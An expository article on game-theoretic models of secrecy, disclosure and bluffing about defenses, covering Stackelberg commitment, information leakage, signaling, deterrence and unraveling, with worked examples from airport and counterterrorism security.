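# Secrecy, disclosure and deception about defenses in attacker-defender games

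## What an attacker can learn about a defense

An attacker-defender game is a mathematical model of a conflict between someone who protects something and someone who wants to damage, steal or enter it. The defender chooses protections, and the attacker chooses whether, where or how hard to attack. Researchers have applied these models to airports, ports and computer networks. Two of the resulting programs, both described in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014), went into service in the United States. ARMOR helps police at Los Angeles International Airport decide which access roads get checkpoints and which terminals get bomb-sniffing dogs, and IRIS assigns armed air marshals to commercial flights.

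A defender decides both what to protect and what to let attackers know about her defenses. She can tell the truth, say nothing or mislead them (the literature often makes the defender "she" and the attacker "he"). Which of these helps her depends on what he would otherwise believe and what he can find out for himself. In *A review of attacker-defender games*, Hunt and Zhuang (2024) reviewed 127 journal articles and found that most assume perfect rationality, risk neutrality and complete information. This means that the attacker always picks his best option, cares only about his average payoff, and knows the other side's aims and means. Under complete information, the defender's budget, costs and priorities are already common knowledge, so she has little left to hide except her choice of protections.

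### Players, moves and payoffs

In the standard security game, as Korzhyk and colleagues define it, the defender has limited resources, such as guards or dog teams, to cover a set of targets, and the attacker picks one target to attack. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if the attack runs into a resource and one for each side if it does not. The only restriction is that covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Their interests need not be exact opposites. For example, an attacker may care about the cost of mounting the attack or the propaganda value of a famous building, even when neither matters much to the defender.

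*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) uses a simpler form of the attacker's payoff. He gets zero if he stays away. If he attacks, he gets his valuation of the target times the probability of success, minus the cost of the attempt. The defender loses her own valuation of the target times the same probability, plus the cost of whatever she signals about her defenses.

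That leaves the probability of success. Modelers usually take it from a contest success function, a rule that turns the efforts of the contestants into their chances of winning. In the simplest one, the attacker's chance is

attack effort / (attack effort + defense effort).

The Tullock function sets an attacker's chance of success equal to his effort divided by the total effort of both sides. Equal efforts give him a chance of 1/2, and a defense effort four times his own gives him 1/5. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) traces the function to the study of rent-seeking, where firms or lobbies spend money to win a favor. Returns diminish on both sides. Against an attack effort of 1, raising the defense from 1 to 2 cuts the attacker's chance from 1/2 to 1/3, but raising it from 2 to 3 only cuts his chance to 1/4. An attacker who makes any effort keeps some chance, however strong the defense.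 The formula is undefined when neither side makes an effort, so *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) limits its formal treatment to contests in which at least one side does.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) derives the ratio from a race between an attacker searching an AI system for a flaw and a defender searching for the same flaw in order to fix it. Each finds it after a random, exponentially distributed waiting time. The chance that the attacker finds it first is his discovery rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If he does, he profits until the defender repairs the damage, so quick repair also makes the attack less attractive. He gives up once the defender's discovery rate times her repair rate reaches a threshold, which rises with the value of the exploit and his skill at searching and falls with his costs.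 In an illustrative example, not fitted to data on real attacks, the threshold is 4. The attacker searches and wins half the time when both of the defender's rates are 1, but does not search when both are 2.

In this model, the attacker observes the defender's rates before he decides. An attacker who overestimated them might give up on a system he could have broken into, and one who underestimated them might waste effort on a hopeless search.

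### Defense policy and today's placement

A defender with one dog team and three terminals gains little by sending the team to the same terminal every day, because anyone who watches for a week can learn which two are unguarded. She can instead choose the terminal at random each day. Game theorists call a single fixed action a pure strategy and a set of probabilities over actions a mixed strategy. The defense policy is the set of probabilities the defender uses. The placement is the terminal where the team is on a given day.

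Coverage is the probability that a given target is protected when the attack comes. In a small example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender has three targets and two feasible arrangements, one covering the first and second targets and the other covering the second and third. If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between them, coverage is 1/2 for the first target, 1 for the second and 1/2 for the third. An attacker who knows these figures can work out his average payoff at each target. He doesn't need to randomize, because a mixture of attacks can never beat the best attack in the mixture. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) makes this point for a game between attacking and defending drones.

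An attacker may know the probabilities with which a defender randomizes without knowing which arrangement she has chosen on a given day. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), in which a defender chooses which links of a network to monitor, shows why this difference matters. If the attacker could see each day's arrangement before choosing his route, the defender's expected result would be an average of her results from the fixed arrangements. That average cannot exceed the best of them, so she would gain nothing by randomizing. Randomizing helps her only because the attacker has to choose his route knowing just the probabilities.

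Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, analyze a case in which an intruder can reach his target by either of two short routes or by one longer route, and the defender can place a single detector at one of four points. If the intruder sees the detector, he takes a short route that is clear and gets through with probability 0.80. If he knows only that each point is equally likely to hold it, his chance on either short route is three quarters of that, or 0.60. Hiding the defense made no difference in their analysis of a warehouse robot, the MiR100, where the best defense and the attacker's success rate were the same whether he saw the deployment, held a probabilistic belief about it or knew nothing. They attribute this to the system's layout, which left him few other routes to take even if he knew where the defenses were.

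### Simultaneous play and commitment

Play is simultaneous when neither side knows the other's decision when making its own, as Zhuang and colleagues explain. The two decisions may be months apart. Modelers therefore often use simultaneous play to represent secrecy. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

In the Stackelberg model, the defender first commits to a policy that she cannot secretly change, and the attacker observes it before he acts. She works out the attacker's best reply to each policy available to her, then chooses the policy that gives her the best outcome after that reply. Under the usual assumption that an attacker who is indifferent between two options takes the one she prefers, she never does worse than in simultaneous play.

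*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the standard explanation of how an attacker can observe the probabilities in a defender's strategy, which is that he watches her over time and she acquires a reputation for a particular mix of actions. This explanation fails if he strikes without watching first. Korzhyk and colleagues think this likely where surveillance is expensive, the measures are hard to see (undercover officers, for instance) and no insider is available to help. They suggest that simultaneous play may then describe the situation better. But simultaneous play requires the attacker to work out the defender's policy from her payoffs, which he does not need to know when he can observe the policy, and it is hard to see how he would know them.

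Papers in this literature use "Stackelberg" differently. For Kouam and Rass, the attacker sees the actual deployment, while for Korzhyk and colleagues he sees only the probabilities with which the defender chooses it. The first attacker knows much more, so a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

### Defender types and beliefs

Some of what the attacker would like to know is the defender's private information, such as her budget, her costs, how much she values the target and where it is weak. Game theorists model this by supposing that she is one of several possible types, and that he does not know which. In the two-type model of Zhuang and colleagues, he starts with a prior, the probability he gives to each type before she acts. She then chooses a defense, either a short-term measure such as a police patrol or a longer-lasting capital investment, and sends a signal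 about it. He revises his prior into a posterior and decides whether to attack.

The revision follows Bayes' rule. To update his belief that the defender is strong, he multiplies his prior by the probability of the new evidence if she is strong, and divides the result by the overall probability of that evidence. Say he thinks a strong and a weak defender equally likely, and an attack succeeds one time in five against the strong one and four times in five against the weak one. He attacks and fails. His belief that she is strong becomes

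(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If the attack had succeeded, it would have dropped to 0.2. So an attacker can learn about a defense by attacking it, whatever the defender says. According to the paper, intruders often probe a computer system before they break into it.

The same rule applies to signals. The attacker learns nothing from a signal that both types of defender would send (pooling), but learns the defender's type if each type would send a different signal (separating). Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, describe the general form, the signaling game, in which the sender's message need not match her type and the receiver has to judge how much it reveals, given what each type has reason to send.

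### What can be public or hidden

"Disclosing a defense" can therefore mean several things. The table separates them, with an airport as the example.

| What can be public or hidden | At an airport | What an attacker who learns only this still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| That a defense exists | Police use dog teams | How many teams there are and how good they are |
| How strong it is | The number of teams, and how often a dog finds a bomb | Which terminals the teams favor |
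| The defense policy | The probability that a team is at each terminal | Where the teams are now |
| Today's placement | The terminal with a team this morning | Where the team will be tomorrow |
| The defender's private information | Her budget, her costs, the terminal with the weakest doors | Where she has put her resources |

The rows overlap somewhat, since strength is itself private information whenever the defender knows it and the attacker does not. Most models also assume the knowledge in the first row, so the attacker knows which options the defender has and is unsure only which she took. Zhuang and colleagues mention an exception, a 2005 study of missile defense by Brown and coauthors. In that study, an attacker facing a secretive defender is unaware even of her options, so he cannot revise his beliefs about which one she chose.

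### Truthful disclosure, secrecy and bluff

Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *SECRECY AND DECEPTION AT EQUILIBRIUM, WITH APPLICATIONS TO ANTI-TERRORISM RESOURCE ALLOCATION*, ask whether a defender should give out correct information about her allocation, incorrect information or none. The 2010 model defines these options by comparing the defender's signal with her actual defense. Truthful disclosure is a signal that matches the defense, secrecy is the absence of a signal, and deceptive disclosure, or bluffing, is a signal that does not match. A defender can bluff by claiming guards she does not have or by understating the ones she has.

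These definitions apply whether or not the attacker believes the signal, so a bluff that fools nobody is still a bluff, and a true statement he disbelieves is still truthful disclosure. Pawlick and colleagues define deception more broadly, as intentionally causing a false belief or preventing a true one. Hiding a camera behind a panel and saying nothing about it could count as deception under their definition, but it is secrecy under the narrower ones.

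A defender can also treat different rows of the table differently. For example, a police force can truthfully announce its policy of randomly patrolling every terminal but keep the morning's placement roster secret.

### A running example

Take one target and one attacker. A successful attack is worth 100 to him, and an attempt costs 30 whether or not it succeeds. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the target is unprotected and 0.2 if it is protected. (The simple contest success function gives these figures for an attack effort of 1 against a defense effort of 1/4 and of 4.)

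If he were sure the target was unprotected, he would expect 80 − 30 = 50 from an attack. If he were sure it was protected, he would expect 20 − 30 = −10 and stay at home. Usually he is sure of neither. Let q be his belief, between 0 and 1, that the target is protected. His expected gain is then

100 × [0.2q + 0.8(1 − q)] − 30 = 50 − 60q.

The attacker must rely on his belief, so the target's actual state does not appear in this sum. The gain is positive when q is below 50/60, so he attacks only if he thinks the probability of protection is below 5/6, or about 83 percent.

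## The value of committing to an observed defense

The attacker in the running example attacks whenever he believes the chance of protection is below 5/6. Suppose the defender protects the target nine days in ten, but he believes she protects it only one day in two. He expects to gain 50 − 60 × 0.5 = 20, so he attacks. Against her real policy he loses 4 on average, but she is harmed too, because 26 percent of such attacks succeed. If he had known her policy, he would not have attacked.

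In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) take two conditions for a useful commitment from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The side that makes the commitment must be unable to take it back, and it must be able to tell the other side about it reliably, because a threat cannot deter an attacker who has never heard of it.

### A two-by-two game

Korzhyk and colleagues use a small game to show how much a leader can gain by committing. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

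| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The top row gives the leader 1 more than the bottom row, whichever column the follower picks. If they move simultaneously, the follower therefore expects the leader to choose the top row, so he picks left and she gets 1.

If she commits to the bottom row and he sees it, he picks right and she gets 2. She gives up 1 by choosing the worse row and gains 2 because he changes column. She does better still if she commits to tossing a fair coin between the rows. Both columns then give him 1/2 on average, and if he breaks the tie in her favor by picking right, she gets an average of 2.5. She can get almost as much without relying on the tie-break. If she plays the bottom row with probability 51 percent, he strictly prefers right and she gets 2.49 on average.

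The game can be read as a security problem in which left is a burglary and right is staying away. A burglary lowers the defender's payoff by 2. The bottom row could represent paying in advance for investigators who catch burglars after the event. Hiring them costs her 1 and doesn't reduce the damage, but it makes burglary worse for the burglar than staying away. Whatever he does, she would rather save the money, and he knows this. So he will assume that she hasn't hired them unless he can see that she has.

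Korzhyk and colleagues credit von Stengel and Zamir (2010) with explaining why commitment never leaves the leader worse off, in this game or any other. The leader can always commit to her Nash equilibrium strategy. The follower then plays a best reply to it, as he does in the equilibrium, except that he now breaks ties in her favor. She therefore gets at least her Nash payoff, and may get more by committing to a different strategy. The argument assumes that both sides know the game, and a defender who can hide some of her resources may sometimes do better by not disclosing them.

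### Publishing the policy and publishing the placement

The leader gets 2.5 only if the follower knows that she tosses a coin but not how it landed. If he sees the result before he moves, he picks left after top and right after bottom. She then gets 1 half the time and 2 half the time, an average of 1.5, which is less than the 2 she would get by always playing the bottom row.

Even if a defender publishes only her policy, part of the placement may leak, because an attacker sees one checkpoint as he approaches or an insider talks. She does not choose this leak, unlike a defender who commits to a rule for what she reveals. In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) show how much such a leak can hurt the defender. Their defender has two guards for four targets, and the attacker's payoff is the negative of hers. If he attacks the first or second target, she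 gets 1 if it is guarded and −2 if it is not. For the third and fourth targets, she gets 2 and −1. Without a leak, her best strategy is to cover each of the first two targets with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/3. Her expected payoff is then 0 whichever target he attacks.

Suppose that the attacker always learns whether the first target has a guard today. The defender's result then depends on how she produces those coverage figures. She could guard the first and second targets together with probability 2/3, and the third and fourth together otherwise. The attacker can then infer the whole placement from the first target. If it has a guard, he attacks the third or fourth target and she gets −1. If it has none, he attacks it and she gets −2. Her average is −4/3, which is worse than the −1 she would get by openly keeping both guards at the first two targets every day.

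If she spreads the same coverage over all six possible pairs of targets, he learns less from one glance, and her average rises to −8/9. She does best by changing the coverage, guarding the first target every day and sending the second guard to the second target with probability 5/9 and to each of the other two with probability 2/9. Because the first target always has a guard, he then learns nothing from the leak, and she gets −1/3.

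This defender therefore loses at least 1/3 from a leak at one of four targets, and four times as much if she ignores the leak and happens to pair her guards badly. Leaks also make the best policy much harder to find. A computer can find it quickly when nothing leaks, but Xu and colleagues show that leaks make a key step in the calculation NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case. The calculation remains manageable if only a few targets can leak.

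### When the defender doesn't know whether anyone is watching

In the running example, suppose a successful attack costs the defender 100 and a day's protection costs her 20. If both sides move simultaneously, she cannot protect the target so often that the attacker never attacks, because she would then save money by leaving it open. Nor can she leave it open so often that he always attacks. In equilibrium she protects it with probability 5/6, he attacks one time in three, and her average cost is about 26.7 a day. If she instead commits to the same 5/6 and he observes it, he expects no gain from attacking and stays at home (a slightly higher probability would make sure of this). She then pays only for protection, about 16.7 a day. She saves 10 a day with the same policy because he can observe it.

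Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of security games, a defender who is unsure whether attackers have watched her can use a Stackelberg policy in either case, because every Stackelberg policy is also a Nash policy. This holds when the attacker can strike only one target and any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of them. If there are several Nash equilibria, she can use her policy from any of them, because each of her equilibrium policies is a best reply to any of the attacker's.

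The proof starts from the fact that the defender's Nash policies in these games are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. Suppose a Stackelberg policy gave him more than that minimum. The defender could then add coverage to all the targets that offer him the highest payoff, in amounts that keep them his best options. He would still attack one of them but would be more likely to meet a guard, so the original policy was not optimal. To get the amounts right, she may have to reduce coverage at individual targets, which is why the condition about groups matters.

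Security at Los Angeles airport meets the condition, because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place. Air marshal schedules don't, because a marshal must fly a complete tour and return to his starting point. In principle, he could travel as an ordinary passenger on some flights, but he would have to commit not to intervene in a hijacking on those flights, and the attacker would have to believe him.

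Without the condition, the two models can recommend very different policies. In one of the paper's examples, the defender has one resource that covers either the first and second targets or the third and fourth, and the last two never interest the attacker. An attack on the first target gives her 9 if it is uncovered and 10 if it is covered, while an attack on the second gives her −3 or −2. If she commits to covering the first pair half the time, the attacker is indifferent between its two targets and attacks the first, so she gets 9.5 on average. Under simultaneous play, she gains nothing by guarding targets that nobody attacks, so she moves all her coverage to the first pair. The second target then becomes the better choice for him, and she gets −2. She would do better if she could promise to guard the first pair less, but he has no reason to believe her unless he can observe her coverage.

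Such cases seem to be uncommon when the attacker can strike only one target. For each of many settings, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets. When resources had to cover fixed groups of targets, fewer than 6 percent of games had a Stackelberg policy that was not also a Nash policy, and this share fell to zero as the number of possible groups grew. The share was much higher when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once.

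They explain this with targets that the defender badly wants the attacker to leave alone but can do little to protect. Suppose she loses 11 if he attacks the first of three targets, or 10 if it has a guard. She loses 3 if he attacks either of the others, or nothing if it has a guard. She has one guard, and he can attack two targets. When he observes her defense before attacking, she guards the first target with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. He then leaves the first target alone, and she loses 5 on average. When they move simultaneously, moving the guard cannot change what he does, so she puts it where it prevents the most damage, which is never at the first target. He always attacks that target, and she loses 12.5 on average.

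Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model in which the attacker observes the defender's policy with probability p, and the defender doesn't know whether he has. The model becomes the Stackelberg model when p = 1 and simultaneous play when p = 0. For values in between, the defender's best policy may not be optimal in either of those models. But if one policy is optimal in both, it remains an equilibrium policy for every p, so a defender such as an airport police force does not need to estimate p.

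In the example with three targets, wrongly assuming that the attacker doesn't watch is much worse for the defender than wrongly assuming that he does. If an attacker who doesn't watch behaves as he would in the Nash equilibrium, she loses about 12.8 with the Stackelberg policy, slightly more than the 12.5 she loses with the Nash policy. Against an attacker who does watch, the Stackelberg policy reduces her loss by 7.5. It is therefore the better policy once p, the probability that the attacker watches, exceeds roughly 4 percent. Other payoffs would give other thresholds, and the paper offers its model as a starting point for research, not as a finished tool.

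### How well the attacker has to see

Korzhyk and colleagues cite a terrorist manual as showing that much of the information used to plan attacks comes from public sources. This is evidence that some attackers do research, but an attacker who can find a floor plan may still know little about the probability of meeting a patrol.

The attacker can only estimate the defender's policy from what he observes. Suppose the defender in the running example protects the target with probability 5/6, and the attacker watches for six days and treats the share of protected days as the true probability. He has about a one in four chance of seeing protection on four days or fewer, in which case he attacks. If she raises the probability to 95 percent, that chance falls to about 3 percent. A defender who relies on being watched may therefore need a margin of safety. She would not need it if she published the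 policy and the attacker believed her.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the first mover's advantage. In the two-by-two game, suppose the leader picks a row and the follower receives a report of it that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the follower is certain that she chose the bottom row, he will treat any report of "top" as an error and pick the right column regardless. But then she can switch to the top row and get 3 instead of 2. Because he can foresee this, he cannot be certain that she plays the bottom row. The only equilibrium in which neither side randomizes is top and left, where she gets 1. The same argument holds if the report is wrong once in a million times.

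In reply, van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that this result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. If they are allowed, there is always an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the two-by-two game, the leader plays bottom 99 percent of the time and top 1 percent. A report of "top" is then equally likely to be right or wrong, so the follower is indifferent, and he picks left after about half of these reports. This is enough to stop the leader from preferring top. Her average payoff is about 1.99, close to the 2 she would get from playing bottom if he could observe her choice perfectly. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the point to games with more players. In all but exceptional games, small noise leaves an equilibrium close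 to at least one of the outcomes without noise.

The theory therefore allows both outcomes, and Huck and Müller ran an experiment to see which one people reach. They gave 120 economics students a game with the same strategic structure, in which a leader could commit to an action that by itself lowered her payoff but would lead the follower to act as she wanted. Each student played five rounds, each with a new partner. The follower's information about the leader's action was always right for one group, wrong 1 percent of the time for another and wrong 10 percent for a third.

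| Error in the follower's information | Leaders who committed in round 1 | Leaders who committed in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 percent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 percent | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In an extra session with 10 percent noise and ten rounds, 9 of 11 leaders committed in each of the last three rounds. Bagwell's prediction was fairly accurate in the first round when the noise was easy to notice, but inaccurate after that. Followers mostly trusted the information, and in the noisy games those who received the signal of commitment went against it in only 16 of 212 cases. The leaders had to learn that followers would do this. That is encouraging for a defender who faces a series of new attackers, since the defender is the one who needs the experience. But the students had only two actions each and knew exactly how often the information was wrong, which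 few attackers know.

Observation costs, like noise, can destroy the value of commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* proves that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader's action, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if he could not observe it. If the follower is sure what he would see, he has no reason to pay to observe it, and the leader then has no reason to keep her commitment. This result also depends on the assumptions. The same paper shows that commitment regains its value when the players are boundedly rational and sometimes choose a worse option. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second mover buy a more or less precise signal and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. A defender who wants attackers to know her policy still has good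 reason to make it easy to find out.

### Commitment to the visible part of a defense

Attackers can often see some defensive measures but not others. They can count the uniformed guards at a gate but not the plainclothes officers. Vincent Conitzer models this in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*. The defender can build a reputation only for choices that outsiders can tell apart. Among actions that look the same to them, she will pick whichever suits her best, and the attacker knows this.

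In his example, the defender chooses among four actions and the attacker between two replies. The attacker can tell only whether the defender has played one of the first two actions or one of the last two.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Action 2 | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Action 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Action 4 | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose A. Under simultaneous play, she chooses action 1, which is always best for her, and he chooses B, so she gets 2. With full commitment, she plays actions 1 and 2 with equal probability, he responds with A, and she gets 6.5. With partial commitment this is impossible, because he can't tell action 2 from action 1 and action 2 gives her less, so he would never believe that she plays it.

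She can still use the visible difference between the two pairs. In her best solution, she plays action 1 half the time and action 4 half the time, and he divides his replies equally between A and B. Her average payoff is then 3.5. Given his replies, actions 3 and 4 give her the same payoff, so she has no reason to cheat where he cannot see it. Action 1 gives her 2 more on average than action 4, but he would notice if she played it every time, and she would lose her reputation.

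Partial commitment is better than none in this example, but not always. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study leaders who can commit only to certain sets of actions. If the sets are consecutive, non-overlapping ranges, such as "up to ten guards" and "more than ten guards", the leader's payoff lies between her payoffs with full commitment and with none. With other sets, she can do worse than in any equilibrium of simultaneous play.

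## Truthful disclosure of protections as a deterrent

The attacker in the running example has only one target, so he does not attack once he believes that it is protected. An attacker with several targets may attack another one instead. Whether this deflection is desirable depends on who bears the loss at the other target. A government may be glad to divert an attack from a crowded station to an empty warehouse, even though the warehouse's owner would object.

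### An attacker with unknown preferences

In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) study a defender who spreads her resources over several sites without knowing which one the attacker most wants to hit. They find that she prefers her allocation to be public. Bier (2005) explains the model and its policy lessons in a report with the same title.

In the version with two sites, the attacker's gain from a successful attack on a site differs from the defender's loss. The attacker knows how much he values each site, but the defender has only a probability distribution over his values. Her spending at each site determines the probability that an attack there succeeds. The first dollar reduces this probability the most, and no amount of money reduces it to zero. The attacker observes both probabilities, multiplies each by his value for the site, and attacks the site with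 the higher product.

When the defender protects one site better, an attack there becomes less likely to happen and less likely to succeed, but an attack on the other site becomes more likely.

Suppose the defender loses 100 if an attack on a railway station succeeds and 10 if an attack on a museum succeeds. As in the running example, an attack succeeds with probability 0.2 at a protected site and 0.8 at an unprotected one. She has one team of guards. She is unsure how much the attacker values each site, and she believes his chance of choosing a site equals the probability of success there divided by the sum of the success probabilities at both sites. (This is exactly right if she thinks his two values are independent draws from the same exponential distribution.) Her expected loss is then as follows.

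| Where the guards are | If he sees them | If he assumes both sites are equally protected |
|---|---|---|
| Station | 10.4 | 14 |
| Museum | 64.4 | 41 |

A defender with guards at the station gains 3.6 by showing them, because the attacker becomes more likely to choose the museum. A defender who has put the guards at the museum would rather hide them. Bier makes the same point about defenders who protect low-value sites and leave valuable ones open.

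The gain of 3.6 comes from correcting the attacker's mistaken belief about where the guards are. If he had already worked out that they must be at the station, showing him the guards would change nothing. The general argument for disclosing defenses is the one for commitment in the previous section.

Bier cautions that this result assumes the defender can divide her resources as finely as she likes. Air marshals cannot be divided this way, so when there are too few for every flight, it makes sense to hide which flights have one. Bier thinks that if there were enough marshals for every flight, visibly armed ones might deter better than secret ones.

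The model also assumes that the value the attacker places on a target does not depend on its defense. Some computer hackers take pride in breaking into well-defended systems, and terrorists may get more publicity from a successful attack on the Pentagon than from one on a soft target. In the running example, the attacker would attack a protected target if defeating the protection made success worth more than 150 to him.

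### Sites that are better left undefended

Bier and colleagues find that the defender should sometimes leave a site undefended. She may prefer a site to be more vulnerable even if she could protect it better for free.

The example of the station and the museum shows why. Suppose nothing can be done to protect the station, but guards for the museum cost nothing. Without guards, the attacker is equally likely to choose either site, and the defender's expected loss is 44. With guards at the museum, he chooses the station four times in five, and her expected loss rises to 64.4.

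A site can be too secure even if it is as valuable as the other one. If a successful attack on the museum also caused a loss of 100, reducing the attack's success probability from 0.8 to about 0.33 would lower the defender's total loss from 80 to 66.3, but reducing it further to 0.2 would raise the loss to 68.

A defender may also leave a site open simply because the attacker is unlikely to choose it and the money does more good elsewhere. Bier applies this reasoning to American grants for terrorism preparedness, which at the time guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of the total. Critics complained that Wyoming received more per head than New York. In her view, such spending wastes money and can also push attackers toward places where they would do more damage. She adds that an occasional small attack could be a sign that a defensive strategy is working. This may be true, but a government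 would find it hard to tell such an attack from a failure.

The case for protecting individual sites weakens as their number grows. If a thousand sites look alike to the defender, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the attacker's target, but protecting it costs as much as it would if there were only a few. If there are enough sites, a single defender should protect none of them. Bier suggests raising the attacker's costs instead, for example through better intelligence.

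An attacker who has something to lose may give up altogether, as in the running example. But to deter him fully, the defender must leave him no attractive alternative. In the model in *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018), she must secure every vulnerable facility in advance, with appropriate effort, to deter him from attacking any of them.

Bier finds that the best level of protection first rises and then falls with the attacker's cost of attacking. When this cost is low, raising it makes protection more useful, because protection is then more likely to deter him. When it is already high, he probably won't attack even without protection. She gives the example of allied countries, which spend little on defending themselves against each other.

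### An attacker who can try harder

Instead of giving up or going elsewhere, an attacker may respond to a visible defense by making a bigger effort. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let him choose any level of effort. In one of their examples, the probability of damage is

attack effort / [10 × (attack effort + defensive investment + inherent security)].

Each unit of effort costs the attacker 1. If success is worth 90 to him and the target's inherent security is 1, their formula for his best response gives these figures.

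| Defensive investment | Attack effort | Probability of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6.7 percent |
| 1.25 | 2.25 | 5 percent |
| 3 | 2 | 3.3 percent |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The defender's first investments make the attacker try harder to partly offset them, but the probability of damage still falls. The attacker's effort declines once the investment exceeds 1.25, and he gives up when it reaches 8. An attacker who valued success at less than 40 would never respond to investment by trying harder, and one who valued it at 10 or less would not attack even an undefended target.

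Zhuang and Bier show that the argument for commitment also holds in this model as long as the attacker has a single best response. They conclude that the defender should generally advertise her defenses.

When the defender and attacker move simultaneously, the defender takes the attacker's effort as given and invests until another dollar of defense reduces her losses by exactly a dollar. When the attacker can observe her investment, a small change in it also affects his effort. She should therefore install and show more defense than she would choose in secret if more defense would discourage him, and less if it would provoke him.

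A real defender cannot use the model to determine which case she is in. Zhuang and Bier offer it for qualitative insight and say that its parameters are often difficult to estimate. They also assume that each side knows the other's valuations.

### A defender who has misjudged the attacker

In Bier and colleagues' model, the defender is uncertain about the attacker's values but knows the distribution they are drawn from. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, ask what happens if her beliefs are wrong. They identify two ways moving first can backfire. If the attacker values the targets much more than she believes, she may spend too much on the high-valued ones. If he values them much less, she may suffer more damage because she left the low-valued ones undefended.

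Suppose the defender can divide her guards' time between the station and the museum, and she is sure that the attacker values them equally. She publishes a policy of guarding the station 55 percent of the time. An attack would then succeed with probability 0.47 at the station and 0.53 at the museum. If she is right about his values, he attacks the museum, and she loses 5.3 on average.

If the attacker actually values the station 50 percent more than the museum, he attacks the station, and the defender loses 47. If she had guarded the station all the time, both attackers would have chosen the museum, and she would have lost 8. Always guarding the station is better if she thinks there is more than about a 6 percent chance that the attacker values the station this highly.

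An attacker who can see a finely tuned policy can exploit mistakes in it that he might otherwise miss. A defender who plans to publish her defenses therefore has particular reason to want an allocation that does not depend on accurate estimates of the attacker's values. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2012) had already developed a method for choosing such allocations in *Robust Allocation of a Defensive Budget Considering an Attacker's Private Information*.

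### Silence as a sign of weakness

So far we have assumed that the attacker can see the defenses even if the defender doesn't disclose them. Often he can't, and the defender decides whether to show them to him. A defender who has guarded the wrong site would rather say nothing, so an attacker who knows this can treat her silence as evidence that she has.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out this inference in separate papers of 1981, for sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. Economists call the result unraveling. Applied to defenses, the argument needs five premises:

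1. The defender knows how strong her defense is, and attackers know that she knows.
2. She can prove its strength at little or no cost.
3. A weak defender cannot produce the proof that a strong one can.
4. Every defender is better off if attackers think her stronger.
5. Attackers draw the right conclusion from silence.

Suppose there are five equally common grades of defender, against whom attacks succeed with probability 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. More attackers attack when they expect a higher chance of success. If no defender proves its grade, attackers expect to succeed half the time. Defenders in the two strongest grades can reduce attacks by proving their grade, so they do. The average among the silent defenders is now 70 percent, so the 50 percent grade discloses too. This raises the average to 80 percent, and the 70 percent grade follows. Only the weakest defenders are still silent,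 so attackers can infer that an attack on a silent defender will succeed with probability 90 percent.

In the running example, the attacker makes a yes-or-no decision, which can prevent the process from starting. Suppose there are 100 targets, each with its own attacker, and the owner loses 100 if an attack succeeds.

If half the targets are protected and nobody shows proof, each attacker expects to gain 20, so he attacks. The owner of a protected target loses 20 on average, which she can avoid by proving that she is protected. She will do so if the proof costs her less than 20. Once all the protected owners have shown proof, attackers can infer that the remaining targets are unprotected. The expected number of successful attacks falls from 50 to 40.

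If 90 of the 100 targets are protected, an attacker who cannot tell which ones expects to lose 4 by attacking, and so does not attack. The protected owners are already safe, so even a small cost of proof is reason enough not to disclose. The ten unprotected owners are safe too, because attackers cannot distinguish them from the protected ones, an outcome known as pooling. Disclosure would do harm here, because if all 90 protected owners showed proof, attackers would attack the other ten and succeed eight times on average.

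This silence can end if enough protected owners disclose. If 40 of them show proof, perhaps because customers ask for it, 50 of the 60 silent targets are protected, which is exactly the 5/6 share at which the attacker is indifferent. One more disclosure makes silent targets worth attacking, and every other protected owner then has a reason to show proof as well. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because no protected owner wants to stay silent if attackers take silence as a sign of weakness.

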